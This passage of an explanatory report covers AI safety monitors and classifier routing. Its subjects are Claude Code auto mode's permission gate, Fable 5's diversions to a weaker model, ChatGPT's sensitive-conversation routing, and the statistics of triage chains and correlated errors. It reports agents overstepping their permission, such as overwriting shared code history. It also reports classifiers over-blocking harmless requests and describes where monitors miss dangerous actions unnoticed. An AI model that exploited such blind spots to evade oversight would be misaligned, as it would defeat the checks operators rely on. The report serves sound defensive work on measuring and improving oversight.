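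Sonnet first answers only yes or no on whether to block, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, it reasons through the same material before deciding. Both stages use the same model, and the second costs more mainly because the model writes more. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

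Anthropic tested each stage on actions from its employees' sessions and on invented attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions flagged (of 10,000) | Real overstepping missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

More than half of the misses are actions that were flagged by the quick yes-or-no check but then cleared at the careful reasoning stage. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Sonnet had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

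The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, because all 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In its account, Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the extra compute, but it says the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing of the text.

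The independent study *Measuring the Permission Gate* found far more misses. It used tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope ambiguous. Its 128 scenarios, based on four routine jobs such as restarting a service, produced 253 actions, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%).

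The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that got through never reached the classifier, largely because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Of the 91 dangerous actions that the classifier did check, it missed 64, or 70.3%. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking, and people could reasonably disagree with many of the labels because the tasks were ambiguous by design. Neither the 81% nor the 17% is an estimate of everyday performance, but the gap between them shows how much the measured miss rate depends on who chooses the cases.

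The developer site Hyrax reports another test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Auto mode is a big improvement for a user who clicks "approve" without reading, but Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

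### Fable 5 and the weaker model

Some safety systems change which model a user gets. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less capable and so less useful to an attacker. Routing errors therefore have the opposite of their usual effect, because an honest user who is wrongly flagged gets the weaker model and a dangerous user the classifiers miss gets the stronger one.

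Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms. In a later post, it explained that it gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so the classifiers are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes both correct diversions and mistakes, and it doesn't show how unevenly they were distributed.

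*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected the rates that outside testers encountered. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a tester known as seconds0 also describes trying 120 harmless exam questions.

| Tester | Material | Diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | A mix of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
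| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These testers did not choose their material to represent typical use, so none of their rates describes it. For instance, the overall 36% from seconds0 depends on the choice of subjects. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, 11 of 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards.

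The classifiers also flagged none of the 15 questions on computer security, but security staff have triggered them at work. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine defensive work to Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity classifier may react more to practical tasks than to textbook questions.

Anthropic published less about misses. According to its launch announcement, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks that one outside partner sent, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The announcement doesn't name the partner or give the number of requests.

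### Hidden diversions and later changes

Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that worsened its answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether they were testing the real model, and Anthropic gave way the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It would instead openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

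As Anthropic said in an explanation that Willison (2026) reposted, people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the developer has to make it broader, which produces more false alarms. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, but users who don't know that the system has diverted them can't report the mistake, so the operator loses its best evidence about the false-positive rate.

The visible safeguards became less intrusive over the following months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it in August cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Fable 5.1 followed in September with around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, according to Kelly, writing for the software vendor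 Waxell.

An operator can cut diversions by 85% with a classifier that distinguishes homework from weapons research more accurately, or just by raising the threshold. The only way to know which happened is to compare the miss rate before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

Users who are diverted now see a notice and the name of the model that wrote the reply, and they can edit the message or switch back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic still warns of high diversion rates for cybersecurity work and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. It says its false-positive rates are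 lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, but does not publish the rates.

### Routing people in distress

OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations, which it began testing in September 2025, gives users less information. ChatGPT switches models for a single message and reveals this only if the user asks which model is answering, according to The Decoder. OpenAI first described the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, but Nick Turley later said it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. A user who mentioned a bereavement might therefore have been switched to a different model without needing it.

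OpenAI's announcements about this routing don't report its sensitivity or false-positive rate. OpenAI does say in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. The post's other figures concern the quality of the answers. For example, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, but that comparison doesn't depend on how many conversations the router missed.

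The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, probably helped these users more than a better router could have. Once the fast model handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, little harm followed if the router missed a message that would otherwise go to the fast model. The router still mattered for people who had chosen an older model, because OpenAI moved their sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant too, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

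In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as the times of day when the user is active. ChatGPT applies extra safeguards to accounts the model classifies as under 18. OpenAI can count the misclassified adults who prove their age with a selfie, but teenagers classified as adults are harder to count because they have little reason to report the error.

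### How a company could look for misses

With every monitor described here, people complain when it wrongly blocks a request, such as help with homework, but almost nobody reports that it let Claude or ChatGPT give a dangerous answer. To estimate how often that happens, a company has to review a random sample of the exchanges its first screen cleared, which is slow when misses are rare. If 1 in 100,000 cleared exchanges were dangerous, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

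A company could have its more expensive classifier check the sample instead. In Anthropic's system, checking a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe cleared would add only about 17% to that classifier's workload. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, so the classifier should catch some of the exchanges the probe misses, though not those that both miss.

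The classifier's false positives would also inflate the count. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches them all but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, it will flag about twice as many messages as it should. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates significantly.

Anthropic now retains all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It could use these records to run an improved classifier over exchanges that an earlier version had cleared, and count the dangerous ones that the new version can detect.

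## What a weak first screen does to the oversight behind it

A reviewer, whether a strong model or a person, can catch only the cases that reach it. The share of dangerous cases that a two-stage system catches is therefore

share the triager escalates × share of those that the reviewer catches.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the triager escalates 66 of them. That is about the sensitivity of the Kaiser nurses for critically ill patients. If the reviewer catches 95% of the 66, the system catches about 63 dangerous requests and misses about 37, including 34 that never reached the reviewer.

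| | Triager | Reviewer | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 66% | 95% | 62.7% |
| With a perfect reviewer | 66% | 100% | 66.0% |
| With a better triager | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

Perfecting the reviewer adds about 3 percentage points to the overall catch rate, while raising the triager's sensitivity to 90% adds about 23. A company that upgrades its reviewer but keeps an old classifier in front of it may gain very little. Adding more stages lowers the catch rate further if each one can clear a case. Three stages that each catch 90% of what they receive together catch only 73%.

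Companies accept these losses because the second stage also removes most of the first stage's false alarms, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

### What a more sensitive first stage costs

Lowering a triager's threshold is the quickest way to raise its sensitivity, but it also sends the reviewer more harmless cases. The ambulance tools that Pollard and colleagues compared give a realistic idea of how many more, because US researchers had fitted all nine to the same patients. The table applies four of these tools to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and assumes the reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives.

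| Triager's sensitivity | Triager's false-positive rate | Cases to review | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.2% | 23.9% | 2,430 | 61 |
| 90.4% | 41.6% | 4,210 | 86 |
| 94.8% | 81.3% | 8,140 | 90 |
| 99.8% | 97.5% | 9,750 | 95 |

Raising the catch rate from 64.2% to 90.4% takes about 71 extra reviews for each additional catch, and raising it further to 94.8% takes about 940. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were dangerous, each catch would take about ten times as many reviews. Most companies could afford 71 calls to a language model to stop one request for help with a weapon, but 940 human reviews would be much harder to afford.

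An AI classifier would have its own pairs of rates, perhaps much better ones. But a triager is of almost no use at the most sensitive setting in the table.

### When both models miss the same cases

An operator could instead add a second triager and escalate a case if either one flags it. If each misses 34% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss about 12%, so the pair catches 88%. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

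*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 34% | 66% |

In a chain, it matters less for the reviewer if it would miss mostly the same cases as the triager, because most of those cases never reach it. But the system still can't catch more than the 66% that the triager catches.

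Measured correlations between language models' errors are substantial. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been unrelated.

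Kohli converts the correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The human labellers also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

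Forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so even a router that always picked the best model for each problem would have failed on those. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a shared failure rate of about 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and its margin of error runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

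Models that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate (84.3%) than the best of them alone (90.5%).

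More capable models share more of their mistakes, according to Kim and colleagues and to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

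Getting the triager and the reviewer from different companies may do little to stop them from making the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this kind of pairing with 15 open models from five families, using probes to get each model's verdict on whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

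Pairing models from different families helped only a little because shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, which changing families doesn't improve. Depending on the pair, both models accepted the same false claim in 0.5% to 29% of cases, so an operator would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models. All these studies used ordinary questions, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for disguised requests.

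### Misses that leave no record

An operator who checks only flagged cases can measure the reviewer's performance but not the triager's. In the opening example, the records would show the 63 dangerous requests that were stopped but not the 34 that the triager cleared. If attackers found a wording that halved the triager's sensitivity, the number stopped would fall to about 31, and the operator might conclude that attacks had halved. Retraining the triager on the reviewer's decisions wouldn't help much, because those decisions would include none of the cases the triager had cleared.

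The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it used a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models. It estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. Cheating that people can find by hand may be easier for a monitor to spot.

A random audit of cleared cases avoids that bias, because every missed case has the same chance of being sampled. If a share *q* of cleared cases is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no dangerous cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 300 cases and a share of 1%, this chance is about 5%. So an operator who audits 300 cleared cases and finds no dangerous ones can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of cleared cases are dangerous. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

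| Cleared cases audited, with no misses found | Upper limit on the dangerous share | Dangerous cases possible in 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A limit of 100 in 10,000 is nearly useless if only 100 in 10,000 requests were dangerous to begin with. A triager that escalated nothing would pass the audit of 300 cases about one time in 20. The triager with 64.2% sensitivity, which clears about 36 dangerous requests, would pass about one time in four.

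Finding a miss isn't enough to determine the triager's sensitivity either. Suppose a service handles a million requests a month, escalates 50,000 and confirms that 500 of those are dangerous. It then audits 3,000 of the 950,000 cleared requests and finds one dangerous request. That rate suggests about 317 misses in total and a sensitivity of 61%. But one miss is so little evidence that the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 22% to 98%. If the service audited 30,000 and found ten misses, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to between 46% and 77%.

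### Auditing where misses are likely

A targeted sample can find rare misses with much less work. If 1 in 10,000 cleared requests is dangerous, an operator has to audit about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Suppose 80% of the misses concern biology or hacking, and those subjects make up 2% of cleared traffic. Then 1 in 250 cleared requests on those subjects is dangerous, and about 750 random audits of them give the same 95% chance. The operator still needs some random audits of other subjects to find the other 20% of misses, and has to weight the two samples when estimating the total number of misses.

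A model can also choose what to audit. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims ranked in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector was much weaker on kinds of claims it had not seen in training, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65. An audit that relied on it alone could therefore miss a new kind of attack.

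An auditor with the same blind spot as the triager will clear the cases the triager missed. Gorbett and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were best at exposing shared errors, which is a reason to have the strongest model, or a person, audit a small sample of cases.

### Rules that ignore the model's confidence

An operator can avoid some misses without a better triager by escalating every case of a certain kind, such as any payment above $1,000 or any deletion of shared data, however confident the model is. If such rules covered 30 of the 100 dangerous requests, and the triager caught 66% of the other 70, about 76 would reach the reviewer instead of 66. But the rules would also send the reviewer every harmless case of the same kind. If those kinds made up 5% of traffic, there would be up to 500 extra reviews per 10,000 requests.

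Rules like this work best when the danger is concentrated in a few places. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and found this kind of concentration. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. Those 15 questions accounted for at least a third of all such errors.

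A confidence threshold would have worked badly there. Confidence, measured by how consistently the model repeated its answer, averaged 88% for the harmful errors and 95% for correct answers. However, the researchers identified the 15 questions after seeing the results, whereas a hospital would have to know in advance which topics to send to a doctor.

A simple program can also check whether a rule applies better than a language model can. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to spot when an assistant had shown one customer another customer's data. Some leaks were glaring, such as giving a blood type as a delivery address. On these, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was the right type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% (guessing would score 50%). In a related test, telling the models to make the same check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The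 models were old, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may need less prompting.

It is hard to decide what a rule should cover. Xu also had models rerun a request with different data from other customers and compare the two answers. When they compared only the field the customer had asked about, they missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of harmless answers, because wording varies from run to run. A fixed exemption can also cause misses. For example, Claude Code's auto mode let dangerous edits through because they were inside the project folder.

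### Checking again as a case develops

Hospitals rescue some undertriaged patients by transferring them later, and an operator can likewise triage a long conversation or an agent's work more than once. If a second check caught 66% of the 34 requests that the first missed, the total caught would rise from 66 to 88. The second check needs new information to do that well, because the same model looking at the same text will mostly repeat its mistake. An agent's later actions can provide that information, for example if an agent that sounded harmless at the start tries to open a password file.

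*ReplayRCA* (2026) gives some evidence that cheap models can supervise other AI agents. It tested five models as supervisors that could step in at checkpoints. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash prevented the most damage, with net scores of 29.1 and 27.5 points. But they also wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each checkpoint, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reduces the saving from using a small model.

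False alarms did little harm in those tests. Even the supervisor that interrupted 8 of 25 successful runs changed the results by less than a point, mostly because it sent an email or issued a refund that the agent would have handled itself. Interruptions could do more harm elsewhere, and they become more likely as the number of checks grows. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless runs with 50 checks will trigger at least one. Hospitals have a similar problem with unnecessary transfers. *Secondary overtriage of trauma patients in a trauma center* found that 794 of 3,091 transferred patients (25.7%) had not needed the move.

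### Scoring difficulty and stakes separately

Difficulty and stakes were nearly unrelated in the bug-report experiments, so a triager could give each its own score and threshold. An operator could then be cautious about stakes without escalating every hard task, and could send high-stakes cases to a person when a stronger model would do no better.

Scoring difficulty and stakes separately means more reviews and more testing. If 20% of requests exceed the difficulty threshold, 10% exceed the stakes threshold, and the two are unrelated, the screen escalates 28% of requests for review. Each score also needs its own labelled examples and audit.

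### When the overseen model outgrows its triager

Companies replace their main models every few months, and a triager that worked on the old model's output may do worse on the new one's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. These are the estimated chances of successful oversight when the overseer starts 400 points behind in general ability:

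| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate overseers: a weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as in a triage chain. Success rates are lower when the capability gap between the models is larger.

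A triager has an easier job than these overseers, since it only has to decide whether a case is suspicious enough to pass on. The games are also crude stand-ins for real oversight, and a model that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the task matters as well as the gap in capability. More capable judges did better in debate, but they were no more likely to be misled when the debater was stronger.

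In Kim and colleagues' data, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. A triager weaker than the model it checks would raise similar false alarms about good work, and would also accept mistakes that it would have made itself.

Simple rules may be more reliable than a model's own judgement as the gap between judge and agent grows. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as judges of deception by agents built on the same four models. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents got larger. In a second system, the judge only extracted individual facts, and a logic program used them to work out whether the agent had broken a rule. The smallest judge in this system was more accurate on the largest agents than the best ordinary judge. The method works only for misconduct that someone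 can define in advance.

If a new model's output cut the triager's sensitivity from 66% to 40% while the company raised the reviewer's from 95% to 99%, the system would catch 40% of dangerous cases instead of 63%. The reviewer's test results would have improved, so the company would not notice the decline without a fresh audit of the cases the triager had cleared.
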